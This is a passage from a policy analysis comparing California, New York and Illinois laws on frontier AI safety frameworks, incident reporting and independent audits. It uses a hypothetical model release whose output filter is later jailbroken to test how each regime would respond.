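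The agency's 85-page report went further than the order. Its recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, call for the state, "not companies themselves", to set baseline standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the development of AI that designs its own successors.

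State standards would end SB 53's dependence on each company's promises, which is the weakness at the center of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Their effect on misuse would depend on details the Legislature has not yet settled. A standard requiring an output filter on every dangerous model would create a design duty. One requiring safeguards to withstand a specified amount of expert attack would be closer to an outcome duty and more useful against the jailbreak in the example.

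On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for new laws before they passed (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Senators Jerry McNerney and Josh Becker, who may be among the four, have also made proposals. McNerney's covers safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Becker's is a bill on the pace of AI development. Newsom wanted the Legislature to pass the bills in a special session so that they could take effect sooner. Wolffe thought Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, was more likely to call any such session. Becerra has promised to "move quickly" on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers.

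Unless lawmakers act within weeks, the current version of SB 53 will apply when the developer in the example releases its model in February 2027. Independent verifiers are unlikely to be ready by then, because the September order gives the state until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria and procedures for verifiers' applications.

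## New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which contained the minimum standard that California's SB 53 lacks. It would have required large developers to have appropriate safeguards and banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with wording close to California's. The final version sets no minimum level of protection, but it requires developers to describe their safeguards in more detail than California does and gives a new state office power to write rules.

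### What the June 2025 bill required

The bill, printed as New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. A separate clause banned deployment "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Neither clause named a safeguard, so the bill imposed no design duty. The ban was an outcome duty because it applied even to a developer that had tried hard to make its model safe.

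Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. The bill would therefore probably not have covered a cyberattack that a person directed throughout, and SB 53 does not cover one either.

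The bill also limited a developer's responsibility for what an attacker did with its model. The developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. The attacker's conduct also had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities. This last condition could have weakened the ban considerably, because a developer whose tests showed that its model helped novices with biological weapons could have argued that an attack was possible but not probable.

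### What the amendment removed

A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it, and legislators then enact those changes in the next session as a "chapter amendment". Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, listed as bill S8828 on the New York State Senate website, repealed the original text and replaced it.

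| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | "Appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" applying mitigations, and follow the description |
| Release | Banned if the model would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safety plan | "Reasonable protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk | Protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risk |
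| Test records | Enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments and results |
| Attorney general's access to the unredacted plan | On request | No specific right |
| Failure of controls | Reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | Not reportable in itself |
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
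| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Available to the attorney general | Not mentioned |

The change from spending to revenue exempts well-funded companies with little revenue yet. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, as a likely example. The June bill also covered "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The bill's sponsors wanted to reach companies such as DeepSeek, but the final act has no equivalent clause.

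A few changes broadened the law. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to just over 50, and the definition of catastrophic risk now includes a model that evades its developer's control. The law's opening findings also still call for "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings do not create a duty, but the attorney general could cite them if another clause were ambiguous.

Some accounts describe requirements that the final act does not contain. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that developers would have to warn about unsafe models in their safety plans. The final text has no such requirement, and the closest it comes is the summary of test results in the transparency report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent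 audit, which appears in neither version.

### Why the governor rewrote the bill

Hochul's first proposal replaced the whole bill with SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky reports in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that, according to sources, her message to legislators was "Take it or leave it". Her spokesperson declined to discuss the details, so her reasons must partly be inferred.

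Industry pressure is one likely reason. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress urged a veto, and Chamber of Progress argued that the bill lacked "a concrete benefit to public welfare". The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. Transformer found from public records that the group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against this and other New York bills. During the governor's review, a political fund financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released an advertisement attacking Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, who was running for Congress.

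Bores blamed pressure from large technology companies for the rewrite, according to Fox News. Hochul's spokesperson replied that donations had no effect on the governor's decisions. The timing suggests that the campaign may have changed her mind but does not prove it. Hochul also went further than one important lobby had asked. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, the state's technology association, preferred parts of the original bill to SB 53.

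Consistency with California is another plausible reason, since following two sets of rules would cost developers more. But a company that sells the same model nationwide already has to follow SB 53, so an exact copy would have added little except enforcement by a second attorney general. In the last days of negotiation, legislators won back several differences from SB 53. Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it showed that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Both sponsors were comparing the act with California's law, but it lacks the two clauses in their original bill that would have let a court judge the safeguards themselves.

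### The argument over banning unreasonable risk

Bores defended the original bill as a "basic floor of safety" for companies tempted to take shortcuts to meet profit targets and raise money. He told Transformer that developers had not kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Gounardes (2025) compared the bill to requirements for seatbelts and airbags. The comparison is loose because the bill, unlike car-safety rules, which specify the equipment, let developers choose their own safeguards.

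The best argument for the June bill's ban is that a developer that found a serious danger in its own tests could not have released the model until it had reduced the risk. Under the final act, the developer can publish a summary of the results and release the model anyway, unless its own framework forbids release.

Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" over which risks were unreasonable and left legislators little influence over changing safety standards. This overstates the attorney general's formal power, because the office would have had to sue and persuade a court. In practice, the office's opinion would still have mattered a great deal, because a developer facing a $10 million penalty and a possible court order might have delayed a model or settled before a judge ruled.

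Developers might not have been able to tell in advance whether a release complied, because the bill did not define "unreasonable" or "appropriate" and no agency had authority to issue guidance or approve a release. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society pointed out that many laws rely on the word "reasonable" and depend on how officials interpret it. Courts also judge reasonableness in negligence cases. One common approach compares *B*, the burden of a precaution, with *P* × *L*, where *P* is how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. The precaution is reasonable if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

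The $10 million safeguard from the first section is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of an attack that would cause $1 billion in damage by more than 1 percentage point. If the attack could start a pandemic costing $1 trillion, a reduction of one in 100,000 is enough. There is so little data on such attacks that two honest experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred, and the developer could not know which expert a court would believe.

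That uncertainty would have been greatest in borderline cases. In the example release, the developer's duty to have a filter would probably have been much the same under the June bill as under the EU Code. The outcome of the April jailbreak is the hardest to predict, because a court would have had to decide how quickly a reasonable developer repairs a filter. The developer would at least have had to report the failure within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

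In *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) responded to the claim that developers could not comply. They pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had voluntarily signed the EU Code of Practice. This is a good reply to that claim but a weaker one on predictability, because signatories of the Code write their own criteria for acceptable risk, while in New York a court would have set them afterwards.

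AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That objection to prescriptive rules applies less to a ban on unreasonable risk, since what counts as reasonable changes as safeguards improve. Guidance from a technical agency could have made the ban more predictable, but the June bill created no such agency. Legislators added one in the final act, after they had given up the ban.

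### What New York adds to California's rules

New York's most useful addition for misuse safeguards is a small change of wording. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" mitigation, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" mitigation. Legislators negotiated the difference deliberately, according to City & State, although Wiley treats the two provisions as using the same language. California's lawmakers had taken a similar phrase out of SB 53, so New York's attorney general has a much better argument that a vague framework breaks the law. A detailed framework can still describe weak safeguards, such as relying on refusal training alone.

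Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states cover the same kinds of incident, so a harmless jailbreak is not reportable in either.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will administer the act. It is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. It will receive incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, publish a yearly report from 2028, and recommend changes to the law. Large developers pay the office's costs in proportionate shares. Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, previously ran compliance at an AI security company, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight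 office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

The office can also pass confidential reports to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing the reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. That could alert more officials to a danger, but most of the reports concern incidents and internal use, not how strong a public model's filter is.

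Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it at least every two years. The statement covers the developer's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. After a hearing, the office can charge the developer $1,000 for each day without a valid statement. This is a registration requirement rather than a licensing one, since the act does not let the office refuse a statement because of the developer's safeguards.

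The act exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities, along with Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the act lacks California's whistleblower protections. New York's general whistleblower law still applies, and in September 2026 Attorney General Letitia James publicized a portal for technology workers to report dangerous AI development. James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

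The original bill would have taken effect 90 days after enactment, but the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DIGIT has already opened registration for large developers, who must register by that date.

### Whether the office could demand stronger safeguards

DIGIT may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include providing information after an incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

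These powers probably allow the office to require more detail about safeguards. It could define "in detail" so that a framework must state, for each safeguard, which attacks it should withstand, how the developer tests it and what counts as a pass. The office could perhaps ask for similar facts in the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". A developer would object that the statement is meant for names and ownership, and the items listed in the act support this reading.

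A rule of this kind could make test results enforceable as well as public, because a developer must comply with its own framework, including any test result it promises there. The office could require each developer to publish the number of hours its filter should resist expert attack, without choosing that number itself. The attorney general could then hold the developer to it. Developers could still choose low numbers, but anyone could compare them.

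A rule that required an output filter, or set the minimum number itself, would be much harder to defend, because the additional requirements the act describes all concern reporting and publication. Legislators also removed the duty to have appropriate safeguards, so a developer could argue in court that the office was using regulation to restore a duty the legislature had dropped. The office's best reply would be that the act's purpose includes safety as well as transparency, but the word "implement" is a weak basis for a new design duty.

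There was no public sign of draft rules on safeguards by early December 2026. Any rules would have to go through public notice and comment, as Davis Polk explains, so detailed requirements are unlikely to be in force when the example model appears in February.

State officials have meanwhile shown more interest in stronger laws. In September, Hochul suggested that New York might need an AI "kill switch". *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) called this a "significant about-face". At the end of October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a "RAISE Act 2.0". It would let the attorney general ask a court to stop dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Hochul's amendment had removed the possibility of such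 a court order. Under the proposal, DIGIT could also limit the computing power that developers use for training, and state-licensed examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices. The main duties would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, regardless of their revenue.

### The federal challenge to state laws

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single, lighter national policy. About a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money, according to Best Law Firms' *Federal Push for Uniform AI Rules Collides with New York’s Rewrite*. The order does not itself cancel any state law, which would take a court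 ruling or an act of Congress.

Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign of a lawsuit. The government could argue that the act burdens trade between states or forces companies to speak. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. The amendment made the patchwork complaint less persuasive, because a developer can now satisfy both New York and California with one sufficiently detailed framework.

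The more serious threat to the act has come from Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Federal law would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

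The draft would probably suspend most of the RAISE Act. New York could argue that duties triggered by a model's release regulate its deployment and not its development, but the framework covers decisions throughout a model's life and would be hard to divide between the two.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. A bill that only blocks state laws now has little chance of passing. A compromise that combines stronger federal duties with limits on the states is still possible, since a Democrat helped write the June draft. It would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In October, leading Democrats proposed making it easier to sue AI developers and creating a federal framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans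 To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

A separate federal arrangement, under which developers voluntarily give the government access to leading models before release, does not replace any of these state duties. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard only for incident reporting, and giving the government access to a model does not count as reporting an incident.

### The example release in New York

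By February 2027, the developer in the example must have filed its disclosure statement and paid its share of DIGIT's costs. Daily penalties for failing to file would total $365,000 over a full year, a trivial amount for a company with $2 billion in revenue.

Neither New York nor California requires the output filter, but New York gives the developer less freedom to be vague about it. A framework that promised only "appropriate safeguards" for dangerous models might pass in California if it described some process for choosing them, but New York's attorney general could argue that it does not describe "in detail" how the developer handles mitigation. The violation would be the poor description, so the developer could correct it by describing the same weak safeguards more fully.

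Repeated violations can bring higher fines in New York than in California. The maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the developer breaks its framework by leaving out a promised $10 million safeguard, four violations at the maximum fine would cancel the saving, compared with ten under California's SB 53. As in California, however, a court might count the missing safeguard as only one violation.

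The April jailbreak does not trigger the 72-hour reporting deadline, because nobody has been harmed. DIGIT could learn of it from the researchers, but the act gives the office no power to test the filter or order the developer to fix it. An employee who reported the problem would have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the filter no longer met a standard in the framework, and the framework is somewhat more likely to contain such a standard because New York requires detail.

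## Independent audits and safeguard tests as checks on compliance

California and New York can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, but neither state has given an official the power to test an output filter. Outside auditors could supply some of the missing evidence about misuse safeguards, depending on what they check. In 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring large AI developers to hire an auditor every year, and California passed two laws on auditors.

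In a paper review, the auditor checks whether the developer has the required documents and whether they cover the required subjects and agree with one another. In an adherence audit, the auditor uses internal records and interviews to find out whether the developer followed its framework. In an attack test, skilled testers try to get dangerous help from the model despite its safeguards. Only an attack test directly measures whether a filter works, but it requires the skills that are hardest to find.

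### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026), and it became Public Act 104-0538, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Most of the act copies California's SB 53, including the thresholds for large developers, the definition of catastrophic risk and the ten subjects that a framework must cover. A framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" those subjects, so a developer with a vague framework faces about the same legal risk in Illinois as in California. The act's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and its maximum penalties match New York's.

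The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The clauses on transparency reports and misleading statements have no later start date, so they seem to apply from 2027.

A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Illinois act, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that this goes significantly further than California or New York law. Section 10 contains the duties to follow the framework and publish transparency reports, so the auditor has to do both a paper review and an adherence audit. It also bans materially false or misleading statements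 about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who reads in a company blog post that a filter "stops all known jailbreaks" should ask for the evidence. The audit does not have to cover incident reporting, which is in a different section.

The act does not require testing safeguards by attacking the model. A framework must describe how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, but the auditor can confirm that the review took place without judging whether its conclusion was right. A developer that promised "appropriate" filters and installed a weak one could therefore pass the audit. The auditor would need evidence of the filter's strength only if the framework promised a particular result or the developer had made a specific public claim. Even then, the auditor might accept the developer's own test results. The act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for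 their work, but a developer could argue that this covers documents and not a version of the model to attack.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, and no state official has to approve the choice. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of these models. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. This protects the details of a filter but makes it harder for auditors to recheck their evidence later.

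The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The word "substantially" gives the auditor some discretion. A single skipped filter test might not change the overall verdict, but the report would still have to describe it if it was material.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. This makes an unfavorable report hard to conceal, but officials have no clear right to the full version. Even when they ask for the report, the developer can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and it would want to remove any account of how testers got past a filter. The act exempts unredacted audit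 reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some of them.

A developer that skips the audit can be fined. An unfavorable report is not itself a violation, but it would help the attorney general prove that the developer had failed to follow its framework. Under SB 53, by comparison, California's attorney general has to find evidence of such a failure without an auditor's help.

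### California's verifiers and auditor registry

The California legislature deleted a similar audit requirement from SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Newsom signed two bills about auditors on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), but neither restores the requirement.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, concerns "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognizes as experts in assessing the risks of AI models and choosing assessment methods. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for recognizing them. Newsom's September order set an earlier date, 1 May 2027. Applicants must submit their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider their technical expertise and their independence from the companies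 they assess, and develop procedures for suspending an organization that misrepresents its work or has a conflict of interest.

An organization that meets those criteria might be well qualified to run attack tests. But SB 813 does not specify what the organization should examine in any particular model, and it expressly makes hiring one voluntary. A developer that hires one can pay market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

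Earlier versions of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to volunteer. Under one version, described in the legislative digests that CalMatters collects, private bodies would have certified models and withdrawn certification from those that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is relevant in such a lawsuit but does not decide it. This change removes the danger that lenient certifiers would sell protection from lawsuits, but it also gives developers less reason to pay for a test that might go badly.

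The legislature also gave up a more ambitious plan for official standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) considered the bill in July, when it still concerned a state commission and AI safety standards. The final law has no commission, and the agency will instead convene working groups to help it identify standards. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

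AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. The agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), this means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, covered only audits that a state statute required, which would have excluded audits under SB 53 because it requires none. The final definition includes a voluntary audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework. It may also include an attack test that a developer commissions to show that its filter meets a promised standard. Researchers who attack a model on their own initiative would probably not have to register.

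A registered auditor must report whether the company has "implemented and adhered to" the internal safety protocols within the audit's scope. The report must also disclose any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, for example if the auditor read about a filter but never used it. However, AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, which does not have to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the supporting evidence for ten years, which could help the attorney general in a later investigation.

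The law bars auditors from assessing systems they helped to build. They also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the company during an audit, though they can accept one as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version of the law would have made them wait a year. Registration is little proof of competence, since an applicant mainly supplies contact details, credentials and a description of its methods. The state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

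| | Illinois act | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Does the auditor check that the developer followed its framework? | Yes | Only if hired to do so | Yes, within the agreed scope |
| Does the auditor check that its statements are true? | Yes, on catastrophic risk and the framework | Only if hired to do so | Only if the scope includes them |
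| Must the auditor test whether safeguards work? | No | No | No |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer | Whoever commissions the work, normally the developer | Whoever commissions the work, normally the developer |
| Who receives the findings? | The developer, then the state and the public with redactions | Not specified | The company audited |

McNerney's office called SB 813 "first-in-the-nation" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. In *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

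### Objections to the audit laws

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills. It argued that the state was creating its own audit regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could fragment regulation, Xinhua reported. Levi and colleagues likewise describe the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine, by contrast, considers the laws of California, New York and Illinois similar enough to form a national standard in practice. According to Dougherty, Illinois lawmakers intended this effect and estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market.

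For misuse safeguards, the second view is more convincing at present. The three states require frameworks covering nearly the same subjects, so one sufficiently detailed framework can satisfy all of them, and one audit could check it. Under SB 813, California's agency must accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable. Illinois will let developers comply through an equivalent federal rule if one is adopted and also requires independent audits. Fragmentation would become a bigger problem if each state set its own technical standard for filters, because a developer might then need a different test for each. OpenAI has supported both California bills and the Illinois act. The Next Web reports that the company hopes compatible state laws will eventually become a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism".

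Another objection is that nobody has agreed on how to audit an AI model. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that an earlier version of AB 1405 was "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, so a registry would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, told the same panel that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal.

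Ellerveld's comparison works well for adherence audits, because the framework supplies the standard and auditors in many industries already check whether companies follow their written procedures. It works less well for attack tests, because no equivalent of accounting rules defines an adequate filter. AB 1405 partly accommodates Bennett's point by requiring auditors to follow recognized standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But the state has until 2029 to open the registry, and auditors are unlikely to develop good methods by then without doing audits. Vague frameworks are a more immediate problem, because they leave even adherence auditors with little to check.

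A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may also prefer a lenient one. The bans on fees that depend on the findings do not fully prevent this, because an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract. A state could avoid the problem by assigning auditors itself and billing developers, much as New York bills them for its new AI office, but neither Illinois nor California does this. Illinois's publication rule gives some protection. The report must describe the auditor's methods and carry the lead auditor's signature, so an auditor who overlooked an obvious failure would risk public embarrassment.

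### What would show that a safeguard works

Technical papers on safeguards, as well as opponents of regulation, point to the lack of an agreed test. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* declined to recommend a best combination of safeguards because researchers were still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* still found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, compare them across models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.

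Governments have already had to manage without a common safeguard test. When Anthropic released its Fable model to the public in 2026, US officials feared that people could bypass its safeguards and use its offensive capabilities. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recounts that the officials improvised and passed on their concerns informally. With a common test, they could have asked Anthropic for the model's result and compared it with other models' results.

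Testers first have to be clear about what they are testing, because different tests support different conclusions. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, distinguishes tests of an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and the effect of AI access on what people can do. If a model with its filter switched off gives excellent advice on growing a virus, that result shows that the developer needs a safeguard, but not whether its filter works. A study in which novices use the finished product comes closer to measuring the danger, but it provides little evidence about skilled attackers unless the novices have a jailbreak.

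GovAI's June report makes seven recommendations about what developers should report. It recommends that developers score their safeguards on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk, because a filter that catches questions about toxins may miss questions about viruses. It also recommends that they report how often the safeguards block harmless prompts. Otherwise, a filter that refused every biology question would get a perfect score. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a benchmark that addresses this conflict between safety and usefulness.

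Developers would also report how easily testers bypassed the safeguards and what the model could do afterwards. Both matter because a jailbreak can damage a model's reasoning. A jailbreak that takes an hour to find but produces muddled answers may be less dangerous than one that takes a week to find but leaves the model's abilities intact.

GovAI also wants separate results for each major way a developer offers a model, because a single score would hide differences in safeguards. The same model may have a strict filter in a chatbot app, a looser one for business customers and hardly any for vetted scientists. The report recommends stronger safeguards as a model becomes more helpful to attackers, even within the same capability tier. It also recommends that developers describe how they reassess safeguards after new findings. It supports special access for vetted researchers, with extra oversight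 where a developer relaxes restrictions for them.

Current tests mostly examine safeguards built around the model and don't cover others, such as access controls and account monitoring, well. GovAI therefore sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine results for all these safeguards and indicate which kinds of attacker a release could withstand. This would fill a gap in the EU Code, which lets each signatory choose the attacker in its own misuse scenarios. But a combined rating could hide a serious weakness if good account monitoring offset a poor filter, so an auditor would still need the separate results. GovAI describes the framework as preliminary.

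In October 2026, GovAI applied similar ideas to the AI Act and identified three problems for the AI Office. Companies' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The evaluations focus more on ordinary public releases than on special arrangements, such as programs for trusted users. The Office also has little information about how companies monitor, escalate and respond to new evidence of biological risk, before or after release.

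Five of its nine recommendations are priorities. Two of these are the named responses to capability thresholds and the reports on how well safeguards resist misuse. The other three are to evaluate the risks of trusted-access programs; to set up procedures for monitoring biological risk after release, escalating concerns and reporting incidents; and to report in a standard format how much a model adds to what a user could otherwise do.

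Named responses would help auditors most. If a framework requires a model above a given threshold to answer certain biology questions only for vetted users, an auditor can check the test result and the access settings and clearly determine whether the developer complied. The recommendation on robustness would provide evidence that an adherence audit lacks, because a developer can faithfully carry out its named response and still have a safeguard that fails.

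Companies can adopt many of these recommendations now, but nothing requires them to. GovAI belongs to a consortium, led by the research organization FAR.AI, that the AI Office has hired to monitor how AI could give more people access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to SecureBio (2026), another member. This connection could help turn the proposals into official guidance, but it also gives GovAI some interest in the Office commissioning more evaluations.

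The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of SB 53, whose authors include Ziosi, reached a related conclusion for California. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that eases what the study calls an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. The study finds that California still needs to build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

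The study also warns that early choices will shape the state's approach for years, including which companies the law covers, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. For audits of misuse safeguards, the detail in frameworks probably matters most. Better evaluators will have little effect unless developers hire them, which SB 53 does not require, and write frameworks specific enough to check.

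The study's list of contributors shows how hard it may be to find independent experts. Besides Cuéllar, who joined Anthropic, one author has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves spread expertise, but auditors need people with recent experience of advanced models who have not recently worked on the safeguards they are assessing. Strict independence rules will exclude some of the best candidates, while loose ones will make the audits less credible.

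### Three checks on the example release

The example model comes out in February 2027, before Illinois's audit duty begins and California opens its registry. Suppose the developer volunteers for all three checks in January, and again in May after researchers report the jailbreak. In its framework, the developer promises to use refusal training and an output filter, test both against publicly known jailbreaks before release, and carry out a review within two weeks of any credible report that they have failed.

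| Check | January, before release | May, after the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Paper review | The framework covers the required subjects and promises a filter | The documents may look unchanged and complete |
| Adherence audit | Whether the developer installed the filter and ran the promised tests | Whether it missed a known technique in January, and whether it met the two-week deadline |
| Attack test | Whether testers could beat the safeguards in the time available | Whether the jailbreak, or a variation on it, still works |

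In January, someone doing the paper review would probably find nothing wrong. In May, they would find a problem only if they knew about the jailbreak and noticed that the developer was still advertising the filter as effective. An official who has only the published framework and transparency report is in roughly the same position.

The adherence audit could find a serious fault before release. For example, the auditor might discover that the developer had tested the filter only on plainly worded requests, although it had promised in its framework to test against known jailbreaks. But if the developer had run every promised test, the auditor would give it a clean report. That report would still be correct after the failure in April, because the developer would have kept its promises even though a new technique could defeat the filter.

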